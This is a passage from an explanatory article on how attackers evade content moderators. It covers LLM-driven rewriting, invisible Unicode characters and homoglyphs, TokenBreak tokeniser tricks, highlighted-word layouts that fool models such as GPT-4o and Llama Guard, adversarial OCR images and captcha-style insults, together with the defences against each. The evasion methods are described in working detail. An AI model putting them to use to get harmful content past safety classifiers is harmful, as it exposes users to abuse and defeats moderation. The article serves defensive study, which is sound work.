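This objection is weak when the change is a swapped letter. Hosseini and colleagues assumed that people could read their altered sentences. Gröndahl and colleagues didn't test readers either, but relied on research showing that scrambled letters in the middle of a word cause less trouble than changes at its ends, so their typos left the first and last letters in place. They acknowledged that text without spaces is much harder to read, but argued that readers could still understand it.

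The findings on indirect hate and sound-alikes depend on human labels. Three native speakers judged each comment in Guo and colleagues' study and mostly agreed, but the researchers had already removed comments that were unclear without context. Hartmann and colleagues used texts whose labels at least three people had agreed on. Even so, when they reread the texts that the services had missed, they considered 7% to 12% not hateful.

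The objection matters most for *EvoHarmBench*, where a model decides whether the meaning has survived. Jian and colleagues had people check 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. The model had accepted 272 of these as still harmful, and people agreed about 228 of them, or 84%. It had rejected the other 166, but people still found the harmful meaning in 128. (The paper describes sampling only 260 accepted rewrites, so its counts don't quite add up.)

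Because the model rejected many rewrites that people understood, the researchers call their success rates a conservative lower bound. That claim seems too strong. If only 84% of the counted successes are real, the average of 80.3% falls to about 67%. Adding back the wrongly rejected rewrites could raise it to a little over 80% at most. The true figure is probably between these two, still far above the 38.4% that the moderators missed before.

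A harder problem is that the comparing model is given the original alongside the rewrite, while readers on a platform have only the rewrite. The first instructions to the rewriting model likewise require only that someone who has seen the original can understand the connection. One set of instructions that the system developed calls for hiding contact details in a little story. Someone already looking for a gambling site might decode the story, while everyone else takes it for an anecdote. A few readers who decode it may be enough for an advert, but an insult mostly fails if its target doesn't notice it.

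### What retraining achieved

Gröndahl and colleagues retrained their classifiers after adding an altered copy of every training example. Typos had cut one word-based classifier's F1 from 0.70 to 0.40, and retraining raised it to 0.66. Adding common words had cut the same classifier's F1 to 0.27, and retraining raised it to 0.68. Retraining did almost nothing for word-based classifiers when the spaces were removed, because each comment was still one long word that had not appeared in the training data. Retraining also made one classifier worse at handling added words.

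These recoveries are for the same kinds of alterations as those in the training data. Hosseini and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word, and an attacker who rewrites whole sentences has far more variants to choose from.

Jian and colleagues retrained three of their smaller moderation models on 5,000 real posts from a platform, half of them harmful. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for another and from 90.6% to 92.5% for the third. The training posts were ordinary moderation data, so the experiment doesn't test whether training a model on the rewrites that evaded it would help. The researchers also didn't measure false positives, and a model trained on adverts disguised as anecdotes might flag real anecdotes.

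## How can the software that reads and splits text hide words from the classifier?

Readers can see that "usleess" is misspelt, but other alterations are invisible. Computers store text as numbers, and different sequences of numbers can produce the same word on screen.

The numbers come from Unicode, a standard that covers most of the world's writing systems along with emoji and other symbols. The word "turnip", for example, is 116, 117, 114, 110, 105, 112. A font turns these numbers into the shapes people see, while the tokeniser works from the numbers themselves.

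### Changes that don't show

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four ways to change the data behind a text without changing how the text looks to a reader.

Some characters have no width. One of them, the zero-width space, marks a point where a long line may break, and a writer can put it in the middle of "turnip" without changing how the word looks.

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, often because they come from related alphabets. The Cyrillic letter for the sound "r" looks like a Latin p, but its Unicode number is 1088 instead of 112. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) points out that an attacker can swap such letters without knowing anything about the language. In its tests, the swaps substantially lowered the performance of the language models of the time but affected human readers mildly or not at all.

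Some Unicode control characters set the direction of text. They exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and an Arabic newspaper may quote an English phrase. With a pair of these characters, a file can contain "pinrut" while the screen shows "turnip".

Backspace is also a character, so a file can contain an extra letter followed by a backspace, and software that applies the backspace displays neither. This is harder to exploit because most systems leave out the deleted letters when somebody copies the text, so the attacker has to submit the raw characters directly.

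All four depend on the viewer's software. A font may draw a box where a character should be invisible, and an app may remove the character in transit. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), which tests spam filters for text messages, checked this on phones. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact over both SMS and its newer replacement, RCS, and looked the same on Android and iOS. The study used only those two kinds of invisible attack.

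### One word on its way to the classifier

Suppose a site's clean-up step converts capitals to lower case and removes extra spaces. A zero-width space will usually survive this, because Unicode doesn't class it as white space. The tokeniser then looks for pieces of the text that match its vocabulary. A toy tokeniser might have the vocabulary "turnip", "turn", "pin", "rut", "ip", "i" and "x", and replace anything else with a marker for "unknown".

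| What the file contains | On the screen | Characters | Units the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary word | turnip | 6 | turnip |
| A zero-width space after "turn" | turnip | 7 | turn, unknown, ip |
| A Cyrillic letter in place of p | turnip | 6 | turn, i, unknown |
| "pinrut" between two direction controls | turnip | 8 | unknown, pin, rut, unknown |
| An x and a backspace after "turn" | turnip | 8 | turn, x, unknown, ip |

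The toy classifier gives "turnip" a weight of 1.5. If the other pieces have zero weight, any of these alterations lowers the score of "you useless turnip" from 0.82 to 0.5. Altering "useless" as well lowers it to 0.08, but readers see the insult unchanged.

How much of an altered word reaches the classifier depends on the tokeniser. If the vocabulary holds only whole words, "turnip" with an invisible character inside it becomes a single "unknown" token or is dropped, which makes this a pipeline attack, like removing all the spaces. A tokeniser that uses smaller pieces keeps some of the letters, and a good classifier might guess the rest. Many newer tokenisers can fall back on single bytes and so never need the "unknown" token, but an invisible character still splits a familiar word into less familiar parts. If the tokeniser discards characters it has no entry for, it recovers "turnip" and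 the attack fails.

Pajola and Conti measured these differences on small classifiers that sorted tweets into positive and negative. They put an invisible character between each pair of adjacent letters in the negative words. For a neural network that read whole words, the share of negative tweets mistaken for positive ones rose from 7% to 37%. For a network that read single characters and kept a marker for unknown ones, it rose from 8% to 21%. For the same kind of network without the marker, it fell from 5% to 4%.

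### The tests of 2021

Of the 12 commercial services in the same study, four judged the mood of a text, four translated text, two described the writer's tone or personality, and two moderated content. Pajola and Conti gave them 1,094 hateful tweets with either one invisible character in each negative word or one between every two letters.

IBM's and Microsoft's mood-analysis services almost stopped detecting the hostility. Microsoft's median negativity score fell from 0.95 to 0.05 with the heavier treatment. Google's translator turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you", which would matter wherever human reviewers depend on machine translation.

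The attack had much less effect on the two moderation services. Median toxicity on Perspective fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and the score from Microsoft's Content Moderator fell from 0.99 to 0.86. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would still have flagged the typical tweet. Pajola and Conti suspect that both services split text into characters and ignore the unknown ones, a sensible design for software that must handle typing errors.

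*Bad Characters* reported more damage, probably because its attack searched for weak points instead of following a fixed rule. For each text, the software generated 32 altered versions, kept the most damaging ones, and used them to create new versions, for up to ten rounds. In one example, adding five letters, each with its own backspace, cut the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems on five language tasks, including Perspective and a toxicity classifier from IBM. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change, and three alterations to a text were enough to make most of the systems useless.

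Such a search requires up to about 350 versions of a single text, too many for a social network user to try out as posts. When *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the method against a fact-checking system, the search often selected the names and main verbs, the words the claim depended on.

Altering text can also hide it from people who search for it. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues showed in *Boosting Big Brother* that an attacker can use unusual encodings to manipulate Google and Bing results for chosen queries.

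These figures describe services as they were in 2021, before Jigsaw rebuilt Perspective. A more recent comparison by Yang and colleagues included an attack with homoglyphs (look-alike letters). Microsoft's current service missed 34% of the altered texts and GPT-4o missed 10%. But Microsoft's service already missed between 11% and 39% of the unaltered texts, depending on the category, and GPT-4o missed up to 11%, so the homoglyphs seem to have helped the attacker little.

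### When one extra letter changes the split

TokenBreak, an attack from 2025, targets the tokeniser using ordinary, visible letters. It adds a letter or two to the front of a word that the classifier relies on, so that "turnip" might become "sturnip". People can still understand the misspelt word, but whether the classifier still detects it depends on which of three common methods its tokeniser uses.

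WordPiece works from left to right and always takes the longest matching piece in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "turnip", "stur", "nip" and "s", WordPiece splits "sturnip" into "stur" and "nip", so the unit "turnip" never appears.

Byte pair encoding starts with single characters and joins neighbours in an order learned from how often pairs occurred in its training text. The pair "st" is very common in English, so the tokeniser joins it early. In "sturnip", it therefore joins the "t" to the "s" and can no longer use that "t" to form "turnip".

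Unigram gives every piece a probability and compares complete ways of splitting the word. Suppose the probabilities are 0.01 for "s", 0.0001 for "turnip", 0.00001 for "stur" and 0.0002 for "nip":

"s" + "turnip": 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

"stur" + "nip": 0.00001 × 0.0002 = 0.000000002

The split that keeps "turnip" whole is 500 times as likely, so Unigram selects it, and the classifier receives the word and a separate "s".

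Classifiers that used WordPiece or byte pair encoding were vulnerable to TokenBreak, and those that used Unigram were not. Developers can't normally change a model's tokeniser after training, so the model's family is enough to predict whether it is vulnerable. BERT, an older but still widely used model, uses WordPiece, while its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa uses Unigram.

All the letters of "sturnip" reach the classifier, and a better one could recognise the word, so this is a model attack that preprocessing makes easier. A site could fix this without retraining the model by running a Unigram tokeniser first, to separate the s from "turnip", and then passing the pieces to the model's own tokeniser. This wouldn't help against a character inserted in the middle of the word. If an invisible character separates "turn" from "ip", no way of splitting the text produces "turnip" as a single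 piece.

### What people read from the layout

A text classifier receives text as a sequence of units, while people see a page and can read down a column or pick out the words in bold. An attacker can exploit this difference without changing any words.

ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters, is the plainest case:

```
#  #  ###
#  #   # 
####   # 
#  #   # 
#  #  ###
```

People see "HI", but the data contain only hash signs, spaces and line breaks. A capable model could in principle rebuild the grid from these and recognise the letters. But if an otherwise harmless clean-up step removes repeated spaces and line breaks, it destroys the letter shapes before the text reaches the model, which completes the pipeline attack. The method is clumsy because each letter here takes up about 30 characters, so a post limited to 280 characters has room for only nine letters.

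Yang and colleagues studied a more efficient method, which scatters the words of a message through a harmless text and makes them stand out. For example, readers see "meet me at noon" in "The pool was **meet** lovely and the **me** staff were kind **at** to our children **noon**." Without the bold type, the text reads as a slightly garbled hotel review.

The researchers hid harmful sentences of at most ten words in reviews with top ratings. They made 108 formats by combining six ways of placing the words (such as down the left side, along a diagonal or at random), three ways of breaking them up and six styles (such as bold, colour, highlighting and circled letters). First, 120 people compared formats to find the easiest to read. Then 250 people looked at the best 21 and typed out any harmful words they found. The researchers kept the ten formats in which at least 80% of people recognised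 the message.

The most readable one placed whole words at random and highlighted them, and people recognised the message 92% of the time. The table gives, for some of the moderators, the range of detection rates over five categories of harm when the attacker had one try.

| Moderator | Detected as plain sentences | Detected in the highlighted format |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure service | 61–89% | 12–17% |
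| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 75–98% | 0% |

The paper's headline figures are more extreme, with human recognition above 86% and detection below 1%. They apply to an attacker who may try three formats in turn and succeeds if any one evades detection. The abstract mentions ten moderation systems, but the most complete comparison covers 13.

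The human figures come from people who knew the texts might contain harmful language and were searching for it. Someone scrolling past a hotel review would probably miss more. The participants weren't just guessing, since others who were given the same kind of warning but saw only harmless texts reported harm in only about 3% of cases.

It's less clear how much the typography contributes to the evasion. Mixing harmful words into a friendly review was enough to get about 70% of the texts past Perspective, much as adding the word "love" had done in 2018. With highlighting and random placement, the figure was 99%. But Perspective scores plain text, which doesn't include highlighting, so it's hard to see how the colour could have affected the score. The rest of the gain may come from where the words were placed or from formatting codes included with them. Readers, though, need the highlighting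 to connect the harmful words into a message.

### Cleaning the characters

The usual fix for invisible changes is normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same text into one standard form before the tokeniser splits it. Software can delete zero-width characters, apply backspaces and put reversed text into the order people see. Unicode's normalisation rules include an option that turns circled or otherwise styled letters into plain ones. The rules don't turn Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, because they are different letters. To do that, the software needs a separate list of look-alikes, which the Unicode Consortium also publishes.

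When Pajola and Conti used a simple filter to delete the invisible characters from their tweets, a sentiment classifier produced the same distribution of scores as it had for the originals. They also suggest scoring both the raw and the cleaned text, because a large difference between the two scores is a sign of tampering.

Normalisation can't reconnect words that are scattered across a layout. It may even help the attacker, because removing bold type, colour and line breaks destroys the cues that connect those words.

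### Drawing the text and reading it back

A site can draw the text as an image and run OCR on it, as with PDFs, instead of listing every suspicious character. Two texts that look identical give the same image, so the OCR should return the same result for both. Boucher and colleagues proposed this in *Bad Characters* as a general defence against invisible changes, though it takes more computing power than a filter.

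In *When Vision Fails*, some of the same researchers later broke this OCR defence with combining marks, which are characters that add an accent, dot or stroke to the letter before them (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023). Unicode allows any of these marks on any letter, and several on the same letter, including combinations that no language uses. The marks are visible, so they still appear when the text is drawn as an image, and they can make the OCR misread the letter they are attached to.

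The researchers put Microsoft's TrOCR, a trained OCR model, in front of IBM's toxicity classifier and searched each text for the places where up to five marks would do the most damage. Without marks, the two models together classified 87.6% of the texts correctly. Two marks per text lowered that to below 50%, and five lowered it to 31.8%.

People had little trouble with the marks. Of 194 people who judged whether marked sentences were toxic, between 80% and 99.5% answered correctly, depending on the sentence. The researchers picked a dozen short, fairly mild sentences by hand, which may have helped. They attacked only models that ran on their own computers.

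They recommend returning to cleaning, by deleting the combining marks before the software draws the text, which they say stops the attack completely. Their published filter covers Unicode's main set of 112 marks, including all those used in the experiments, but by their count Unicode has 256. A site that copied the filter unchanged would leave the rest available to attackers.

Drawing the text also brings practical problems that a filter doesn't have. The OCR model takes images of a fixed size, so the software has to cut a long post into parts. If a cut falls in the middle of a word, the OCR may read neither half correctly. If the site draws the text in a different font from the one on its users' phones, the image may not match what they see.

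### What cleaning costs other languages

A site that rejected every post with a zero-width character would block a lot of ordinary writing. Pajola and Conti justify their filter by noting that normal English sentences don't need invisible characters, which is true of English words, but many emoji do need them. The emoji of a woman at a laptop consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop, and without the joiner it displays as two separate pictures. Standard Persian spelling also uses an invisible character to keep the two parts of many verbs, such as the one for "I want", from joining.

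Accents cause worse problems for a moderator, because removing them can turn one word into another. A common clean-up method separates each accented letter into a plain letter and a mark, then deletes the marks. This changes the Spanish word "año" (year) to "ano" (anus), so a classifier that receives the cleaned text may flag harmless new year greetings.

Software can avoid that by first joining letters and marks into single characters wherever Unicode has one, then deleting only the marks left over. This keeps the Spanish ñ and the French é, but it still damages Yoruba, a Nigerian language in which some letters carry both a dot and a tone mark and have no single character for the combination. Hindi also writes most of its vowels as combining marks. These marks are outside the sets that *When Vision Fails* discusses, but a filter that removes everything Unicode classes as a mark would reduce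 the Hindi word "kitab" ("book") to its consonants.

A platform can limit the harm by cleaning only the copy that goes to the classifier. The post then looks right on the screen, but the classifier makes more mistakes on text in languages that depend on the deleted characters. Where the marks matter too much to delete, Boucher and colleagues suggest training the OCR model on marked text instead. They warn that the model might then learn to recognise characters that people can no longer make out.

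A filter that converts every look-alike letter to its Latin twin can corrupt Russian words. For example, it turns "сор", which means litter, into the English "cop". A safer rule is to convert letters only in words that mix alphabets. This catches a single Cyrillic letter in "turnip" and leaves Russian words unchanged, but an attacker can evade it by spelling an English word entirely in Cyrillic. To catch that, the software has to consider the words nearby, since a single word that looks Russian is suspicious in an English sentence but not in a Russian one.

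## What happens when the offending text is inside a picture?

A moderation system can defeat hidden characters by rendering text as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR). Users also post text as images, in memes, screenshots and photos of handwritten signs. For these posts, a text classifier receives only the text that OCR can extract.

### How OCR reads a picture

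Suppose someone posts a photo of a muddy field with "you useless turnip" written across it. The OCR software first searches the image for areas that contain text. It then straightens any tilted areas, splits the text into lines and resizes each line to suit the model that recognises the characters.

According to Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, older text-recognition systems cut a line of text into pictures of single characters and compare the features of each, such as straight strokes, closed loops and crossings, with those of known letters. A cut in the wrong place leads to misread text. If the r and n in "turnip" touch, for example, the software may treat them as one character and return an m. Captchas, the distorted words that some websites use to tell people from bots, exploit this weakness. According to Tricomi's doctoral thesis, *Advancing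 Social Network Analytics*, they are hard for software mostly because it must find where each character is, not because it must decide which character it is.

Newer systems use a neural network that moves along the line in narrow steps instead of cutting it into characters. At each step, the network gives a probability to every character and to a "blank", which means no new character. There are more steps than letters, so the software merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks. The sequence c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". A real double letter, like the one at the end of "useless", needs a blank between the two letters so that they aren't merged.

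Several sequences can produce the same text, so the software has to add up their probabilities. Suppose a faint letter "a" covers two steps, and at each step the network gives 0.4 to "a" and 0.6 to a blank. Taking the likelier option each time gives two blanks, so the letter disappears. That sequence has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But three sequences produce an "a":

"a", "a": 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

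"a", blank: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

blank, "a": 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Together they have a probability of 0.64, so "a" is the better reading. A long line has too many sequences to check all of them, so OCR programs usually keep only the most promising ones as they go.

The text classifier cannot detect OCR errors. In the toy classifier, "useless" has a weight of 2.5 and "turnip" has a weight of 1.5, so errors at different steps change the score by different amounts, depending on which word they affect.

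| What the OCR does | What the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything correctly | you useless turnip | 0.82 |
| Finds no text in the mud | nothing | 0.05 |
| Puts a gap inside a word | you use less turnip | 0.27 |
| Merges the r and the n | you useless tumip | 0.50 |
| Mistakes an e for a c | you uscless turnip | 0.27 |
| Makes both of the last two errors | you uscless tumip | 0.08 |

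OCR errors also reach classifiers when there is no attack. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), models that sort scanned documents by type were 4.1 to 6.0 percentage points more accurate when given text from Amazon's OCR service than when given text from Tesseract, a free OCR program. Amazon's service may be better at reading the short identification codes stamped on the pages, but that could explain at most about a third of the gap.

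### Measuring OCR errors

To measure how far an OCR result is from the true text, researchers count edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character additions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Conti and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text, so that the result always lies between 0 and 1:

normalised distance = number of edits / length of the longer text

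Turning "turnip" into "tumip" takes two edits, replacing the r with an m and deleting the n. The longer word has six letters, so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33. Turning "useless" into "uscless" takes one edit in seven letters, a distance of 0.14. But the smaller error lowers the toy score more, because "useless" has a larger weight. The distance measures how badly the OCR read the text, not how likely the post is to pass.

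Many OCR studies instead use the character error rate, which divides the number of edits by the length of the true text. This rate can exceed 100% if the software adds text that isn't there. If it reads "up" as "update", it adds four letters to a two-letter word, so the error rate is 200%, while the normalised distance is 4/6, or 0.67.

### Turning a word into its opposite

Song and Shmatikov showed in 2018 that small, calculated changes to the pixels could control the output of OCR based on neural networks, just as they could with image classifiers. They made a white-box attack on Tesseract, which was possible because anyone can download its trained model. They chose pairs of words that look alike but have opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend".

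Their method starts with a clean picture x of one word and searches for an altered picture x′ that makes the following total as small as possible:

c × L(x′, t′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

Here t′ is the word the attacker wants the OCR to return. L is the negative logarithm of the probability the OCR gives that word, so it approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1. For the faint "a" above, with a probability of 0.64, L would be about 0.45. The other term sums the squared pixel changes, which keeps the altered picture close to the original. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

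The researchers tested 120 pairs of antonyms in 16 fonts, slightly altering the image of one word so that Tesseract would read it as its opposite. This worked in 79% to 97% of cases, depending on the font, and the original word remained easy to read. They also altered whole documents. After they altered the images of a few words in an email welcoming an increase in US forces in Afghanistan, the OCR output described a decrease.

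To test how this affected later software, they fed the OCR's output to text classifiers. They used film reviews from two collections and first found replacement words that would mislead a classifier that judged whether a review was positive. In one collection, replacing 1% to 2% of the words made the classifier give the wrong answer with high confidence, while the other required about 30%. The researchers then made pictures of 250 reviews from each collection so that the OCR would read the replacement words instead of the originals. The classifiers had judged all the original texts correctly, but their accuracy on the OCR's output was 0% for one collection and 5% for the other.

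With news articles on four topics, the attacker could even choose which wrong topic a classifier assigned. When the classifier received Tesseract's output, it put 86% of the texts under the topic the researchers had selected. The output didn't have to read well, since only a program received it.

None of these classifiers moderated content, but evading a moderator should be easier in one respect, because the text can be misread as any harmless or meaningless word rather than a particular one. Tesseract also returned nothing for pictures it classed as too noisy. Song and Shmatikov counted those as failed attacks, but they could succeed in evading moderation if the pipeline treats an empty result as a picture without text.

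The method is otherwise poorly suited to evading moderation. Pictures made to fool the new version of Tesseract didn't fool the old one, which split lines into characters. They also didn't fool OCRopus, which uses a neural network too, because it first turns every pixel black or white, which erases almost all of the change. Even with the same program, an altered word stopped working when the researchers moved it to another document, because the network reads each word in the context of its line. The attack would be of little use to a forum user who doesn't know which OCR program a site runs or how the site prepares pictures for it.

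### Offensive words drawn as captchas

Visible distortion is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the details of one OCR program. Conti and colleagues tested whether offensive words drawn in the style of captchas would get past automated moderators. The idea was plausible, since their survey of Instagram found people already posting text in forms that software might struggle to read.

One study began with a list of English words associated with hate speech and kept the 502 that Microsoft's text moderator flagged when typed. Since the moderator recognised all of these words as text, the OCR must have misread any that got through as a picture.

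The researchers drew each word in four styles, which gave 2,008 pictures. One style was plain text on a white background. Two were heavily distorted, with changes drawn from a set that included rotated and wavy letters, mixed fonts and colours, noisy backgrounds and symbols on top of the word. The researchers designed the fourth themselves, using fewer changes so that it would be easier to read.

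The words in the plain pictures were not disguised, but Amazon's and Microsoft's image moderators let every picture through, and Google's let through 96%. These services looked for things such as nudity and violence and did not cover text in pictures. All three companies also sold OCR, and Microsoft sold the text moderator that recognised all 502 words, but a site had to connect the OCR to a text moderator itself.

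Conti and colleagues then extracted the text with OCR from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Tesseract and passed it to Microsoft's text moderator. This almost closed the gap for plain text, but words in the two heavily distorted styles still got past nearly every time, and those in the lighter style about 80% of the time. The researchers hadn't adapted their pictures to any of the OCR systems, so an attacker with no access to the moderator could do the same.

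*Turning captchas against humanity* (Conti, Pajola and Tricomi, 2023) is the journal version of the study. A chapter with the same title in Tricomi's thesis uses a stricter list of 197 words that Perspective also flagged. The results are much the same. Google's image moderator passed 97% of the plain pictures and labelled the other 3% "spoof", a category for pictures altered to be funny or offensive. It may not have recognised the words in that 3% either.

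### If captchas are broken, why does this work?

Machines can read distorted words, and text captchas were already a weak defence against bots by this time. Tricomi dates their decline to 2014, when Google demonstrated that software could solve even the most complicated ones. In *The Matter of Captchas*, Ousat, Schafir and colleagues (2024) found that a pre-trained solver could handle unfamiliar text captchas with very little extra training.

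But someone who builds a captcha solver knows that the picture is a captcha and usually knows its style, while a moderator receives mostly ordinary photos, with no advance notice of which ones contain distorted text or in what style. Conti and colleagues tested general-purpose OCR products, and reading distorted text is a different task from reading a scanned letter.

The two uses also need very different success rates. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) cites an ideal in which people solve a captcha at least 90% of the time and scripts solve it less than 0.01% of the time. The target for scripts is so low because a bot can keep trying. The lighter style would fall far short of that target, because ordinary OCR read about one word in five well enough for the moderator to flag it. But it works well for evading moderation, since the other four in five get through.

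People could read the distorted words without much trouble. Conti and colleagues asked 50 volunteers, most of them from their university, to read distorted pictures of harmless English verbs and type what they saw. The volunteers gave the right word 94.5% of the time. Most of the errors were small, with a character error rate of 1.3%. The volunteers also rated how hard the words were to read, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), and the average for each style was between 1.3 and 1.5.

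The volunteers had as much time as they wanted and knew that each picture contained a word. Someone scrolling through a feed might not try to read it. Still, the low difficulty ratings suggest that people could read a short insult at a glance, and its target has more reason than most to look closely.

It's harder to tell how the results would carry over to whole sentences. The study used single words, so the moderator had only one chance to catch each picture. If a sentence had two offensive words and the OCR lost each one independently 80% of the time, it would lose both in only 64% of posts. But a moderator may need more than one word to recognise a threat. Losing "legs" was enough to get the threat on the bus-stop photo past the toy classifier.

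The pictures contained only the word, so there was no racist drawing or weapon for an image classifier to detect. The services tested date from 2021 and 2022. The researchers did not try the pictures on a live social network, because that would have meant posting hateful content. Platforms may use their own OCR, human reviewers or account information, none of which the experiments measured.

### Detecting the distortion without reading the words

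The best fix would be OCR that can read distorted text, but Conti and colleagues had no large collection of such posts to train it on, so they tried to detect the pictures without reading the text in them.

For their first detector, they trained image classifiers to tell captchas from ordinary posts. They used 7,700 captchas in 11 styles from websites such as eBay, Baidu and Wikipedia, and ordinary pictures from Pinterest, Twitter or Flickr. When the test captchas came from the same 11 styles, the classifiers were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995.

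The researchers then tested the classifiers on three distorted styles of their own that weren't in the training data. They ran 36 tests, covering every combination of four kinds of classifier, three sources of ordinary pictures and the three styles. In 29 of them, the classifier caught none of the distorted pictures. The highest detection rate was 52%, for a heavily distorted style that resembled some of the training captchas. The classifiers had evidently learned to recognize the 11 styles in the training data but very little about distortion in general, so an attacker could evade them by changing the style.

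Email filters had faced a similar problem when spammers put adverts in pictures. Tricomi mentions a survey, then ten years old, that described the problem as solved. The methods it covered either read the text with OCR or looked for pictures similar to known spam, and neither works well against a new style of distortion.

Outlier detection doesn't need examples of each style. It learns what ordinary posts look like and flags unusual ones. In this study, an existing image network turned each picture into 512 numbers, so that similar pictures were close together. The best method tried, local outlier factor, compares how isolated a picture is with how isolated its neighbours are. If a picture is 6 units from its nearest neighbours, and they are typically 2 units from theirs, it is about three times as isolated as they are and probably an outlier. For an ordinary picture, the ratio is close to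 1.

This method reached an average F1 of about 0.8 and detected pictures in every style, including the new ones. Its detection rate was highest for the lighter style, at up to 96%, and lowest for one of the heavily distorted styles, at 60%. So the pictures that were easiest for OCR to read were also the easiest to detect by their appearance.

However, the detector also flagged about 9% of harmless posts according to the 2022 paper, or about 5% according to the thesis. Either rate would be a serious problem on a large platform. The thesis's description of the test sets indicates that over a third of the pictures were captchas, far more than any real site would receive. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 posts contain distorted offensive text. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 80 offensive posts and 4,995 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags would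 be correct, or fewer than 1% if it wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless posts.

Tricomi argues that some of these false positives deserve attention anyway. The researchers looked through all 1,515 of them. Of the 506 from Twitter, 36% had text on a busy background, which OCR may misread, but only 13 clearly called for moderation, including eight pornographic pictures and three gory ones. On Flickr, at most 15% of the flagged pictures had any text, so the detector was mostly picking out unusual photos.

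A platform could send the pictures that such a detector flags to reviewers, or collect them as training data for better OCR, where false positives matter less. The thesis doesn't recommend simply blocking them all, since people write on busy backgrounds for innocent reasons and would feel censored. Reviewers could also use outlier detection to discover a new style of distortion, then train a classifier to find many more examples of it. The classifiers did very well at this task.

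### Has OCR caught up?

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci et al., 2026) notes that earlier tests of commercial moderators mostly examined text, and that much less is known about how well the image services withstand simple visual changes. Recent OCR tests deal mainly with blur, noise and awkward camera angles rather than deliberate evasion. These tests can't show how many of the 2,008 pictures would pass moderation today, but they do show that good results on clean text are a poor guide to results on other text.

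*Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) compares how well ten systems read the script used for Hindi. The systems include recent general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as specialised OCR software. On 100 clean images, all ten had character error rates below 4%. Blurring the images raised the error rate of one specialised model, DeepSeek-OCR, to 112%, so it must have added text that wasn't there. Blurring hardly affected EasyOCR, a more traditional program.

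EasyOCR still isn't a safe choice. In *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology* (2026), EasyOCR and Tesseract did so badly with a stationary camera that the researchers left them out of the tests with a moving one. PaddleOCR, which is free, was about as accurate as Google's paid service. A site that picks its OCR from a published ranking may therefore get quite different results on its own users' memes, and it can find out only by testing the software on those memes.

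Larger models aren't always more robust to distorted pictures. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tests how well models can read and reason about text in pictures with blur, snow or shifted colours. Commercial models held up best, and systems that combined separate components lost accuracy more steeply. In one family of open models, the 14-billion-parameter version kept 84% of its accuracy under the worst conditions, while the 38-billion-parameter version kept 79%, even though the larger one was more accurate on clean pictures.

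Multimodal models don't need a separate OCR step, but they still have trouble with partly covered, handwritten and decorative lettering, according to *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026). In an example of partly hidden text from *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Optical Character Recognition in Dynamic Video Environments* (2025), two traditional OCR programs failed even on the word "Direction". GPT-4 and Gemini read more of the text, but they guessed at what they couldn't see, and Gemini turned "BASE" into "BASELINE". A moderation model that guesses like this might recover a partly covered insult, but it might also find an insult in a harmless picture where a lamp post hides half a word.

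## How do altered pictures mislead image classifiers?

An attacker who wants to post a photo of a knife on a site that forbids pictures of weapons has to make the site's image classifier misclassify the photo. This is a model attack, because the photo has no lettering for OCR to misread and the classifier receives a smaller copy of the same photo that people see. The attacker can calculate a faint pattern of changes that suits a particular model, or apply an ordinary filter, such as one that turns the photo into a negative.

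### How tiny changes add up

A simplified weapons classifier takes greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. Each of the 10,000 pixels has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and a weight of either 0.0002 or −0.0002. The classifier starts at −3 and adds each pixel's brightness multiplied by its weight. For a photo of a knife, the total is 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

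An attacker who has the weights can make every pixel with a positive weight one step darker and every pixel with a negative weight one step brighter. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but there are 10,000 of them:

1 × 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2

The total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the photo passes. People would see no difference, because one step is the smallest change in brightness that the file can store.

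If the attacker instead brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The total would typically move by about 0.02 (0.0002 times the square root of 10,000) and be as likely to rise as to fall.

This explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker changes each of n pixels by ε, the total changes by ε × m × n. The change in the total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if ε stays the same. The researchers tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

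In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, but a white-box attacker can still calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the score:

altered picture = original picture − ε × sign(gradient of the score)

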